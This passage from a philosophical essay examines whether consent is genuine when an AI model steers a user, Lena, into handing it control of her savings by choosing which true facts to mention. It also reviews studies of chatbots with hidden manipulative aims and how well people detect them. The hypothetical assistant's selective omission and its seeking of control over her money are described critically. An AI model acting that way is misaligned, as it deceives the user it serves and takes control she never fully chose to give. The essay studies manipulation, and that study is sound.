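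In a supplement, the researchers address this by splitting the control scenarios by their first ratings. Just after the conversations, ratings had moved for the persuasion scenarios but not for the control scenarios, whether the control ratings started high or low. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't seem to explain the immediate effect, although the comparison for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

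The two-week result is less secure. Between the first session and the follow-up, the control ratings that had started high also fell. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, because the persuaded ratings held steady while the controls drifted. But to show that, they needed to test whether the persuaded ratings changed more than comparable control ratings between the first rating and the follow-up, and they report no such test. If the controls had caught up, the chatbot would only have made the change appear sooner.

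Even the immediate effect may not be entirely due to persuasion. Participants in the control conversations talked about pets and similar subjects, while the others spent five minutes thinking about the scenario. People may moderate a first reaction just by thinking about a case for longer. A neutral discussion of the same scenario would have been a better control.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This does not follow, since someone can notice that a friend is trying to persuade her and still like him just as much. To find out whether participants noticed, the researchers would have had to ask them.

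It is also doubtful that these were changes in values. A participant who judges the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressure he was under may care about fairness as much as before. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which might also have changed if their values had shifted. On average, people who started on one side of the midpoint were still on that side two weeks later, unlike Sally, whose reversal happened overnight. Lena's case is a little closer, but her change was in the order of her priorities, and the study did not measure how people rank their values.

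### Aims the user does not know about

In the study by Shen and colleagues, many participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, might get one that secretly promoted larger and riskier investments. Other participants got a chatbot with a hidden aim meant to benefit them, or with no hidden aim at all.

The researchers then checked whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's minds. They had GPT-4o score every transcript for things like deceptive language, unfairness and manipulative tactics. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change in belief (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

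This may partly reflect GPT-4o's weakness as a judge. But a well-chosen fact could also plausibly change a person's opinion when clumsy flattery would not. Lena's transcripts contain no guilt-tripping or false urgency. If the assistant did anything wrong, it was in how it chose its remarks, and a transcript does not include the remarks it decided against.

Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. In it, people who talked to an AI with a covert manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The AI was nearly as effective with the objective alone as when it was also given psychological strategies. If that is right, giving an assistant a goal that depends on what the user decides may be enough to make it manipulative, even if its developer did not design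 it to be.

Telling people how a chatbot is manipulating them may reduce its influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people in the US discuss a topic with a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. About half of them used an interface that marked manipulative replies, named the tactic and stated the chatbot's hidden aim. People who saw these labels moved 3.3 points towards the belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

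The first of those figures probably overstates the chatbot's effect. The researchers offered people topics on which their initial ratings were low, so some of the rise may again be regression to the mean. But that would affect both groups alike, so it doesn't explain why people randomly assigned to see the labels moved 12 points less. Part of that difference may arise because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them are reluctant to report that it changed their minds.

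The labels were also better than a user could get in practice, because the chatbot had to plan its tactic before writing each reply and the interface took the label from that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Naming the tactic might not help Lena much anyway, since a thoughtful friend could have made the same remarks. Learning what the assistant was trying to achieve would probably help her more. The experiment can't show how much revealing the aim adds to the warning's effect, because participants saw the tactics and the hidden aim together.

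People can also know about an influence without resisting it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or otherwise tried to steer them. Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. This is better evidence than the likeability ratings from Hong Kong that people miss such influence.

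Participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations without a warning, and 53.7% when a simple warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. Yet with the warning they were no better at flagging manipulation and did not report being more aware of it. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention another experiment in which people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them often chose the product it promoted anyway. Lena, too, might have signed even if she had suspected what her assistant was doing.

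### Defending a choice one did not make

Lena can explain why she signed, and on a structural theory her endorsement makes the agreement her own. Research on choice blindness suggests some caution about such explanations. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to read pairs of AI-written answers and choose the better one. Four times per person, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases.

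One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The results don't show that people sincerely endorsed the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, as though they partly remembered it. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, and nine people described them afterwards although they hadn't objected to any at the time. Participants also had little reason to care which answer was better. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the switches. Lena cares a great deal about who controls her savings, so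 she would presumably be harder to fool.

Lena also knows that she signed and what she signed, and the reasons she gives did lead her to do it. The experiment shows that people can fluently justify a choice they did not make, so her ability to defend her decision is weak evidence about how she came to make it.

Choice blindness may matter more as a way of changing people. According to Wu, earlier researchers found that when they secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, those people's voting intentions shifted too. This is closer to bypassing than anything the persuasive chatbots did, because people changed their minds in response to a false belief about their own opinions rather than an argument they could assess. An assistant could try the same thing by telling Lena that she had always said she hated dealing with her accounts. Lena's assistant can't use this method, because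 it never says anything false.

The experiment by Smith and colleagues bears more directly on Lena's endorsement. At the end, the researchers told all participants what the chatbot had been trying to make them believe and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who had not seen the labels. So people may think well of advice partly because they do not know why they received it. Lena says she would sign again, but she does not know how the assistant chose its remarks.

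### From opinions to permission

People may change their survey answers without changing how they act, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues looked at what people did with real money. Each of 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, most of them talked for about ten minutes to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

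The canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that discussed something else. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave, but the charity had already received the first donations.

Donating is a kind of consent, so the result shows that an AI can persuade people to give a small permission. But they gave it to a charity, and it covered at most a pound they had just received. Lena gives her permission to the party that persuaded her, and it covers her savings for as long as she lets the arrangement continue.

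People sometimes follow a chatbot's advice when much more is at stake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a nationally representative trial of 6,474 people, in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. Taking advice is different from handing over a decision. A woman who moves her savings because a chatbot recommends it has made that decision herself and can ignore the next recommendation, but if she lets the chatbot manage the money, it can make later decisions without asking her.

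None of these experiments measured whether people would give that kind of permission to the AI that had persuaded them. It could be harder to obtain than a donation, since people tend to be careful about who controls their money. It could also be easier than expected if the assistant has been useful for weeks and the request seems like a small extension of what it already does. The two parties in the experiments were strangers, whereas Lena's assistant has been talking with her for six weeks when it asks for her permission. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective.

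## Can true and relevant reasons still make a choice less one's own?

Lena's assistant gave her good reasons, she thought about them, and they moved her roughly as good reasons should. If her agreement is still less her own than it seems, something must be wrong with an influence that worked entirely through her judgement. Mele's principle was designed for sudden, radical changes, so it helps little here. John Christman's theory of autonomy is more useful because it covers any trait a person has acquired, however slowly.

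### Would she disown it if she knew?

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary politics only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, Christman thinks her autonomy is in question. More generally, he thinks a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it were she to reflect on it in light of how it developed, whether or not she ever does.

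Someone who is deeply alienated from a desire feels constricted by it, as if by an external force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Mixed feelings about a desire don't amount to deep alienation. Christman thinks an ironic acceptance of one's own inner tensions is inevitable and perhaps healthy, so his test is easier to pass than Frankfurt's demand for wholeheartedness. But Christman also asks people to consider where their desires came from, which Frankfurt doesn't.

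Christman's newer theory depends on the person's attitude to the trait, given its history. A man may think his parents were too strict and still be content with how he turned out. According to Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, Christman's original theory depended on whether the person approved, or would have approved, of how the trait developed. Lena would probably fail the original test, since few people would approve of what the assistant did, but it is harder to tell whether she would pass the newer one.

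Suppose someone shows Lena a list of every remark the assistant considered, including those it held back, with its prediction of how each would affect her. She may well be furious. She might say that the assistant had manipulated her, but that she really had been wasting her evenings. Her liking for ease would then be her own by Christman's standard. Or she might see that liking as something the assistant had put in her, and want her old caution back. Her story doesn't settle how she would react. By Christman's standard, two women could therefore have identical conversations with the assistant, and the resulting preference could be one woman's own but not the other's.

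That seems acceptable for a preference, but consent is a decision. Lena could still value ease but cancel the arrangement because she has learned that she can't trust the assistant with her money, and perhaps hire an accountant instead. Her preference would then pass Christman's test even though she rejected the agreement she had signed. If we apply the test directly to the decision, her agreement looks much less likely to pass.

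Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that the test is too weak. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. Quante argues that he must mean the deep kind, since ruling out every kind would be about as demanding as requiring wholeheartedness, which Christman rejects. But Christman describes a deeply alienated person as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others, and many people who are well short of wholehearted are nowhere near that condition. If Lena felt uneasy about her new priorities for months but got on with her life, Christman would have to count those priorities as autonomous.

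Quante prefers to treat people as autonomous by default and then consider challenges. This approach suits consent rather well. We normally take a yes at face value, but learning that the requester controlled what the person heard seems a good reason to re-examine it.

### Shaping the standards of reflection

By the time Lena reflects on the list, the assistant has been influencing her thinking for six weeks. Suppose that in the fourth week it remarked, truthfully, that everyone's preferences come from somewhere, and that her mother and her bank had also chosen what to tell her about money. When she later sees the list, she shrugs, and so she passes Christman's test, but partly because the assistant prepared her to.

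Weimer makes a general version of this objection. A person's present psychology determines how she would respond to learning about her past, so Christman will have trouble distinguishing between two people who now think alike but came to do so in very different ways. Mele's Beth, for example, might simply be grateful if she found out about the brainwashers.

Under Christman's safeguard, the imagined reflection doesn't count if distorting factors guarantee a particular result. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering alternatives, and an education that leaves her hardly able to raise questions. The remark about Lena's mother is unlike these because it is true, Lena can dispute it, and it doesn't guarantee any result. Broadening the safeguard to cover whatever makes one result more likely would mean that a philosophy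 teacher who had honestly persuaded Lena that origins don't matter had distorted her reflection too. Christman acknowledges that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent.

Another option is to ask Lena as she was before the first conversation, when the assistant had not yet influenced her standards. But people's earlier selves can be poor judges of their later values. The new father who stopped caring about promotion might once have been horrified by the idea, but that wouldn't show that his new priorities were not his own.

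It is fairer to ask the earlier Lena about the method than about the result. Would she have agreed to six weeks of conversation with a system that chose its remarks to get her signature? She could say no to that and still be open to changing her mind about money.

### Indoctrination and foreign wills

Indoctrination raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its victims may reason competently and sincerely endorse what they have learned, and Mirja Pérez de Calleja has argued that some of them count as autonomous on all the standard accounts. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, suggests that they lack social autonomy, a kind of freedom that consists in not being subject to foreign wills.

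Many people get us to do things without subjecting us to their will in this sense. On Garnett's account, another person's will is not foreign to me if I can understand that he intends to get me to do something by certain means, and I would not repudiate that intention if I knew about it. The means matter as well as the goal. A hypnotist whom I hire to help me stop smoking doesn't subject me to a foreign will, although her influence is not rational. Someone who forces atheist arguments on a religious fundamentalist may subject him to a foreign will even if the arguments are excellent, because he cares more about keeping his faith than about following the evidence.

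Garnett adds that my failure to repudiate the intention must not itself be a case of subjection to a foreign will. This addresses the remark about Lena's mother more directly than Christman's safeguard does. If the assistant made that remark to get her to shrug later, and she would have objected to being prepared this way, her shrug doesn't count. The assistant might also have influenced how she feels about being prepared, so the condition may need to be applied again. Garnett requires only that applying it repeatedly eventually gives a definite answer.

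A person is more subject to a foreign will the more strongly she would repudiate the influencer's intention, the more the influence raises the probability that she will do what he intends, and the more specific his intention is. For example, someone who gets me to stay in my room controls me more than someone who gets me to stay in the country.

Garnett uses this to explain how education differs from indoctrination. The difference is otherwise puzzling, because teachers also shape children on purpose and usually without their consent. He compares two imaginary schools. At Indoctrination High, pupils acquire rigid beliefs that no new evidence can shake. At Enlightened College, teachers present what they teach as provisional and encourage pupils to criticise it. Teachers at both schools intend their pupils to believe the truth, but at Indoctrination High that means a particular list of doctrines,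 while at Enlightened College it means whatever turns out to be true, which is a much less specific aim. Teachers at Enlightened College also can't predict what their former pupils will think in twenty years.

By this comparison, Lena looks more like a graduate of Enlightened College, because her mind is open and she can revise any of her priorities. But Garnett points out that manipulators need rigid beliefs in their victims only because they are bad at predicting people. A being like Mele's goddess Diana could leave Ernie's attitudes entirely flexible, because she knows how he will revise them. An assistant with a good enough model of Lena could do the same on a small scale. The assistant's aim, getting her to sign one agreement, is also about as specific as those of Indoctrination High. Present systems predict people only modestly well, which limits how far Garnett's point applies to them.

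The assistant gives Lena good reasons, but it is trying to get her to sign, which is a different aim from getting her to act in accordance with the reasons, whatever they support. Garnett says that most rational agents willingly endorse any attempt to get them to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who would welcome such an attempt could well repudiate an attempt to get them to sign, so Garnett's claim does not commit him to excusing the assistant.

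Even if Lena is subject to the assistant's will, we can't use Garnett's theory to decide whether her consent is valid. He treats social autonomy as an ingredient of a good life and explicitly separates it from questions about rights and wrongs. He also thinks people need only enough of it to live well, so someone who is otherwise independent could lose a little of it through one signature and still flourish. He doesn't think moral responsibility requires social autonomy either, so Lena may be fully responsible for signing.

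### Can honest argument manipulate?

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, takes up the wrong in such conversations more directly. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her position. She thinks they are true but would mislead him, so she never mentions them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and he has willingly joined the discussion. Breakey argues that Anna still manipulates Bob, and that there is good reason to think she wrongs him. He calls what she does rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

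1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of some thesis.
2. The persuader sincerely believes the thesis to be true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect such omissions.

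The assistant meets the first, third and fifth conditions, assuming that Lena regards it as a helper and not as a salesman. It may not meet the second, since nothing in the story implies that it believes signing is good for her. It doesn't meet the fourth either, because it leaves remarks out when they would make her less likely to sign, whether or not they would mislead her. Failing to meet these conditions hardly excuses the assistant. Breakey says that arguing in a way that avoids one of his conditions may still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons, and Anna at least thinks she is leading Bob to the truth.

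One of those reasons is that the listener has not consented to being persuaded in this way. People who argue for something usually present themselves as frank and well informed, which makes their case more convincing. Rational manipulation fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. The assistant would fail too, because if it told Lena each evening that it was leaving out whatever might make her hesitate, she would start looking for what was missing.

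Another reason is respect for people as thinkers. Breakey holds that respecting someone's reasoning means giving her reasons, but also accepting that we may learn from her and can think a question through together. A friend who learned how much Lena cared about knowing where her savings were might conclude that the arrangement didn't suit her, whereas the assistant used the same fact to decide what not to mention.

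### Forty facts

Suppose there are 40 true facts relevant to Lena's decision, 20 in favour of signing and 20 against, all equally important. The assistant selects 20 to tell her, 18 in favour and 2 against. The 2 against might be the risks and costs it states when it asks for her consent.

Suppose also that Lena starts with even odds that signing would be better for her. Each fact in favour multiplies those odds by 1.2, each fact against divides them by 1.2, and the facts are independent.

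| What Lena hears | For signing | Against signing | Odds that signing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| A balanced half of them | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| The assistant's selection | 18 | 2 | about 18 to 1 |

The last figure is 1.2 multiplied by itself 16 times, because the 2 opposing facts cancel 2 of the 18 in favour. Lena ends up about 95% confident in something that the full set of facts leaves completely open. All 20 facts she heard are true and relevant, and she weighs each one correctly. Her only possible mistake is treating them as a fair sample. A random draw of 20 of the 40 facts would include 18 or more in favour about once in 3.8 million attempts.

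Real facts differ in importance, and one serious risk can outweigh a dozen conveniences. A persuader could exploit this too, by mentioning ten facts on each side but choosing the ten weakest for one side, so that the conversation looks balanced. The calculation also ignores how Lena's priorities change as she listens. Eighteen remarks about time and effort keep her thinking about time and effort, so the importance she gives each new fact depends partly on which ones she has already heard.

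The example also shows why having a lot of information does not protect people. Chatbots seem to persuade partly by giving more information than people do, and someone who has just heard 20 accurate facts will probably feel well informed.

### Teachers, lawyers and friends

The obvious reply is that respect for autonomy recommends rational persuasion. If we want to change someone's mind, we should give her reasons and let her decide. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024) define rational persuasion as intentionally bringing someone to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons for it, some of which she recognises and acts on. Their definition doesn't require the persuader to give every reason, or a balanced set. If the assistant can have intentions, it seems to have rationally persuaded Lena.

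Nobody can give every reason. A teacher leaves out most of what she knows, a defence lawyer does not volunteer evidence against her client, and a friend who thinks you should leave your job will dwell on how miserable it makes you. If the selection of reasons alone made a choice less one's own, hardly any choice made after talking to someone would be fully one's own.

Breakey can accept most of this. Persuaders with limited time may lead with what they consider the strongest points, and emphasizing some evidence is not rational manipulation. But in long or repeated discussions the persuader eventually has a chance to mention the rest, and six weeks of conversation is surely long enough.

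He also excuses omissions that the listener should expect. Jurors know that rules keep some evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, out of the trial. Customers know that salespeople are there to sell, and nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. People who know they are getting one side can look for the other, and in court an opposing lawyer will supply it. Lena has no warning that she is getting one side. Labeling the assistant as one that gains from her agreement would help, though Breakey warns that roles can be ambiguous. If the assistant has spent weeks answering her questions, it may still seem like an adviser after she has read the label.

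The friend is the hardest of the three cases. On Breakey's account, your friend manipulates you if she hides the good news about your job because she is sure you would overrate it. Many people would call this ordinary friendship, but they might feel differently if they discovered that their friend had been doing it for six weeks and had a financial interest in their resignation.

How the assistant responds to questions also matters. If Lena had asked, "What are the arguments against this?" and the assistant had given her all 20, she would have little to complain about. If it had given her only the two weakest, everything it said would still have been true, but her not having asked would no longer be an excuse. Defenders of rational persuasion are right that Lena was free to ask or to look elsewhere, which distinguishes her case from the brain implant. But people don't usually look for missing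 evidence unless something suggests that it is missing.

### Influence that tracks reasons

The philosopher Moti Gorin has defended another view, that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the temperature did. A card with "20°C" painted on it will be right on a mild day, but it does not track the temperature. Like the thermometer, an adviser who tracks reasons would give different advice if the reasons were different.

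By this standard the assistant is closer to the card. Lena would have heard the same 20 facts even if there had been 200 against signing. She can learn from the 18 favourable ones only that at least 18 exist, which is very weak evidence about the overall balance. Her own judgement tracks reasons in that she would have dismissed an irrelevant or false remark, but it can't track reasons she never hears.

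The reason-tracking view and Breakey's view differ on Anna. Suppose she formed her opinion after studying the evidence carefully and fairly, and would argue the other way if the evidence changed. Her influence on Bob then tracks reasons quite well despite the omissions, much as a doctor's short recommendation can track a long medical literature. Breakey would still say that she manipulates Bob, because he hasn't had the chance to judge evidence he would have found relevant. Which view seems right may depend on what we want from other people's arguments. Anna serves Bob well if he mainly wants true beliefs, but if he wants to judge the matter for himself, she has made part of that judgment for him.

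The lawyer creates the opposite problem. She would defend her client whatever the evidence, so her speech doesn't track the reasons, yet it seems wrong to say that she manipulates an informed jury. A supporter of the reason-tracking view could reply that the trial as a whole is supposed to track the reasons, even though neither lawyer does. That seems right, and it suggests judging the assistant's remarks together with all the other information Lena had. If she had also spoken to an independent adviser who listed drawbacks, the same 20 remarks would have done much less damage.

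An unbalanced process can still lead to the right answer. Perhaps the evenings are worth more to Lena than control, and she would have signed after hearing all 40 facts. If so, the outcome has not left her worse off. But the assistant would have sought her signature even if hearing all the facts would have changed her mind, and she had no way to tell whether it would.

### Explaining without manipulating

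A useful AI assistant has to explain things, so its designers have a practical reason to want a definition of explanation that excludes manipulation. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have debated whether such a definition is possible. Stuart Armstrong doubts it in *How much can value learning be disentangled*. He imagines a well-meaning AI that has something important to tell him. It will simplify, leave out arguably relevant details, emphasise what helps him understand and play down what would confuse him. A smart manipulator would do exactly the same. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because an AI could manipulate someone while telling them the whole truth, just by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

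Armstrong considers whether explanation differs from manipulation because it leaves the listener with a better understanding. He thinks understanding is very hard to measure, and that an AI rewarded for producing it would still be aiming at a particular state of mind in its listener. He concludes that there is no boundary between the two, although extreme manipulation is recognisably different. Designers could ban some practices and try to give AI systems values close to ours, so that the systems have less need to manipulate us.

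One commenter on the post objected that a teacher who aims at understanding would then count as manipulating her students, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we can't decide who is right without using some of our own values. Another commenter answered that the post shows only that naive definitions fail, which is far from showing that no definition exists.

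A third commenter thought that better understanding would not be enough to rule out manipulation, and gave an example. Suppose you expect one slot machine to pay 1 per play on average and a second to pay 2. They actually pay 1/2 and 2/3, so you are too optimistic about both but correct about which is better. Someone then shows you many true results from the second machine. Your estimate for it falls to about 2/3, while your estimate for the first stays at 1, so you switch to the first machine, which is worse. You have made a worse choice because your beliefs became more accurate. The commenter would call this manipulation if the person did it on purpose.

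Lena may be in a similar position. Suppose she was too optimistic both about managing her own money and about handing it over. The assistant told her, truthfully, about the hours she spent and the transfer she forgot. She would now be realistic about managing the money herself but still too optimistic about handing it over. Yet a test of her knowledge would show steady progress, because she learned something every evening.

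The critic who had brought up teachers suggested a way around measuring understanding. An AI could estimate how useful each piece of information would be to the user, given her beliefs and preferences, and choose what to tell her on that basis, without aiming at any particular conclusion. Under this rule, the assistant would mention the drawbacks of handing over the money as soon as they mattered to Lena's decision. The commenter who had brought up slot machines was not satisfied, partly because a person can tell someone a useless and saddening truth without manipulating him. This shows that the rule is a poor definition of manipulation, but it could still be a good rule for an assistant to follow.

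Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that our intuitive idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. Everyone's wants have causes, but we tend to think of them as uncaused. If Bob tricks me about what a button does and I press it, we trace the event to Bob's will and treat me as his instrument. Byrnes thinks that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether she is expressing her own agency, and the less a concern about manipulation will constrain that system.

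This is close to the manipulation argument against compatibilism, and compatibilists have a familiar answer. Byrnes may be right about what people picture, but a distinction can hold even if the picture behind it is wrong. Neither Christman's account nor Garnett's requires Lena's wants to be uncaused. Both ask how she would respond to learning what caused them, and that question makes sense however predictable she is. On Garnett's account, predicting her well gives the assistant more control over her, so the idea of control is still meaningful.

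Byrnes has reason to want more than this, because he is looking for a definition that would restrain an AI far more capable than any person. He reviews several proposals and rejects them all for his purposes. One is Max Harms's stopgap, which would penalise an AI for any change it makes to a person's values, compared with what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even talk about the history of philosophy. Another is to ask whether the AI moves people towards or away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

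The proposal nearest to Lena's case is that an AI should provide information without trying to influence what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because an AI that doesn't care what we end up believing will explain things badly. He wants it to notice when we are confused and work hard to correct the confusion, and he doubts that anyone can change people's beliefs without changing their desires.

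That is a reasonable worry about conversations on everything an advanced AI might discover, but it seems less serious for a single request. An assistant could care a great deal whether Lena understands the arrangement and not at all whether she signs. Her wants might still change as she learned more, but the assistant would correct her misunderstandings even when this made her less likely to sign. One could test this with a user who wrongly believes she can't lose money under the arrangement, and see whether the assistant corrects her.

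It would still have to choose which facts to mention first and whose priorities to follow. If it selects the facts most useful to the Lena who cares about control, she will hear mostly about access and oversight. If it selects for the Lena who has begun to prefer her evenings, she will hear more about convenience and may come to prefer her evenings even more.

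## Does it matter that an agent, and not chance, shaped the reasons?

Suppose a fault makes Lena's assistant pick its remarks at random, and it happens to pick the ones it would have chosen to get her signature. She hears the same 18 facts in favour of signing and the same 2 against, becomes just as confident, and signs. Her picture of the arrangement is as lopsided as before, but nobody was trying to get her to say yes, and many people would feel less uneasy about her agreement for that reason. Philosophers who give soft-line replies to manipulation cases disagree about whether that reaction is right.

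De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, sort these replies into two families. On bypassing views, Sally is not responsible for killing George because she acted on values she acquired without using her capacities to assess, endorse and revise them, and because the change in her values was so great. On manipulator-focused views, she is not responsible because killing George was somebody else's project. Both excuse Sally, so philosophers compare them on cases where nobody has a project.

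### A storm and a machine

Natalie is as gentle as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, thinks things over, and kills her neighbour. Most people who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie too. On bypassing views, both women have the same excuse. On manipulator-focused views, Natalie has no excuse, because a storm has no projects, and defenders of these views are often happy to accept this. Manipulator-focused views handle Ernie's case better than bypassing views do, because a goddess designed him before he had any capacities to bypass.

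Natalie's case suggests that a person can have an excuse even when nobody manipulated them. It doesn't show that a manipulator never makes a difference, and Xiaofei Liu denies that such cases count against manipulator-focused views at all. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, quotes Liu's example, in which Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals work on his senses, shape his character and values, and prompt him to think in particular ways in particular situations. He happens to end up thinking just like an ordinary person and meets all the compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Under the influence of the signals, he plans and carries out White's murder.

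Liu argues that this Plum is responsible because he does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. If so, the case is a problem for rival bypassing theorists rather than for manipulator-focused views. If bypassing theorists say that the signals excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they say that he is responsible, they must say the same when a person sends identical signals, which commits them to the hard line.

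De Marco replies that the example could describe two different cases. In a strong version, the signals suddenly overturn values that had kept Plum from even wanting to kill White. Plum then has an excuse, but ordinary people in a deterministic world don't, since determinism doesn't suddenly overturn their values in this way. In a weak version, the signals only prompt thoughts that Plum can assess. He is then responsible, even if a person sent the signals, and De Marco remarks that this is hardly a hard line to take. Many cases will fall between the two, and De Marco suggests that responsibility may decline by degrees as the bypassing does more damage.

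This answer seems right. Liu compares the milder kind of signal to provoking words from a friend who knows the person well, a description that almost fits Lena's assistant. A bypassing theorist who follows De Marco would therefore call Lena responsible for signing whether the remarks came from a scheming assistant, a tactless friend or a faulty machine. If the assistant's aim makes a difference, the other family has to explain why.

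### Somebody else's project

Gideon Yaffe explains the difference in terms of what a manipulator would do if the manipulation started to fail. He imagines a man whose captor keeps him in a dark room from early childhood to make him too docile to rebel against a monarch. Another man grows up in the same conditions through misfortune. If the captive became rebellious, his captor would correct him, but nothing would correct the unlucky man. For the captive, Yaffe says, "fewer lives are available". His explanation fits Lena's assistant, which would also have kept trying if it had failed at first.

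But a manipulator's readiness to step in can't be the whole explanation. De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally's manipulators could die as soon as they had implanted her new values, and she would seem no more responsible. A person can also be responsible when someone is standing by. In a well-known kind of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and would make him choose a certain way if he weren't about to anyway. The man chooses that way unprompted, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers hold him responsible even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise. It seems that a manipulator has to intervene to undermine responsibility, but needn't stay around afterwards. Lena's assistant intervened every evening, and switching it off an hour before she signed would not have undone that.

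Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if another agent effectively intended it and brought it about by actually intervening, unless the person had arranged the intervention. One difficulty is that this covers trivial cases. If a friend suggests that Carl eat a Snickers because he is cranky, and he does, the theory makes him less blameworthy for breaking his resolution to give up snacks. Waller can say that the reduction is tiny, but her conditions don't explain why it should be tiny for Carl and large for Ernie.

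De Marco and Cyr use cases where the manipulators' plan goes wrong to argue against several theories that tie the excuse to what the manipulator intended. Suppose the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but she kills her other neighbour, Henry. Or suppose they meant to operate on another woman, Hallie, but had the wrong address. In both cases Sally does something nobody planned for her to do, yet she seems as innocent as in the original story.

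These are good objections where someone has rewritten Sally's mind, because bypassing explains her innocence whatever the psychologists intended. They are less persuasive where nothing has been bypassed. Suppose the assistant's remarks about wasted evenings backfire, and Lena hires an accountant and deletes the assistant. The assistant influenced this decision as much as her signature in the original story, but few people would doubt that the accountant has her permission. The assistant's aim does seem to matter here.

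Still, pointing to the assistant's aim doesn't explain why that aim matters. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, makes a similar complaint about recent replies that focus on finding a difference between manipulated and merely determined people. He thinks the real threat is that manipulated people may be counterexamples to the leading compatibilist conditions, in which case a compatibilist would have to say what those conditions leave out.

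### Finding the source of an action

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias try to say what is missing. They argue that a responsible person must be the causal source of her action, and that a manipulated person isn't. Their 2017 account, as De Marco and Cyr set it out, works like this:

1. Take a possible cause and an effect. Change the cause from outside, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the effect changes. If it reliably does so in at least some circumstances, the first thing causes the second.
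2. Ask how well different settings of the cause predict different effects. If a world-class darts player aims for the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, the dart will land somewhere else accordingly. A bad player's aim predicts much less.
3. Ask how well the connection holds up when the circumstances change. A shot to the heart will kill someone in nearly any circumstances, while a shot to the leg may kill only if there is no medical help nearby.
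4. Compare all the earlier causes of the action. Its source is the one whose connection with it is strongest on both counts.

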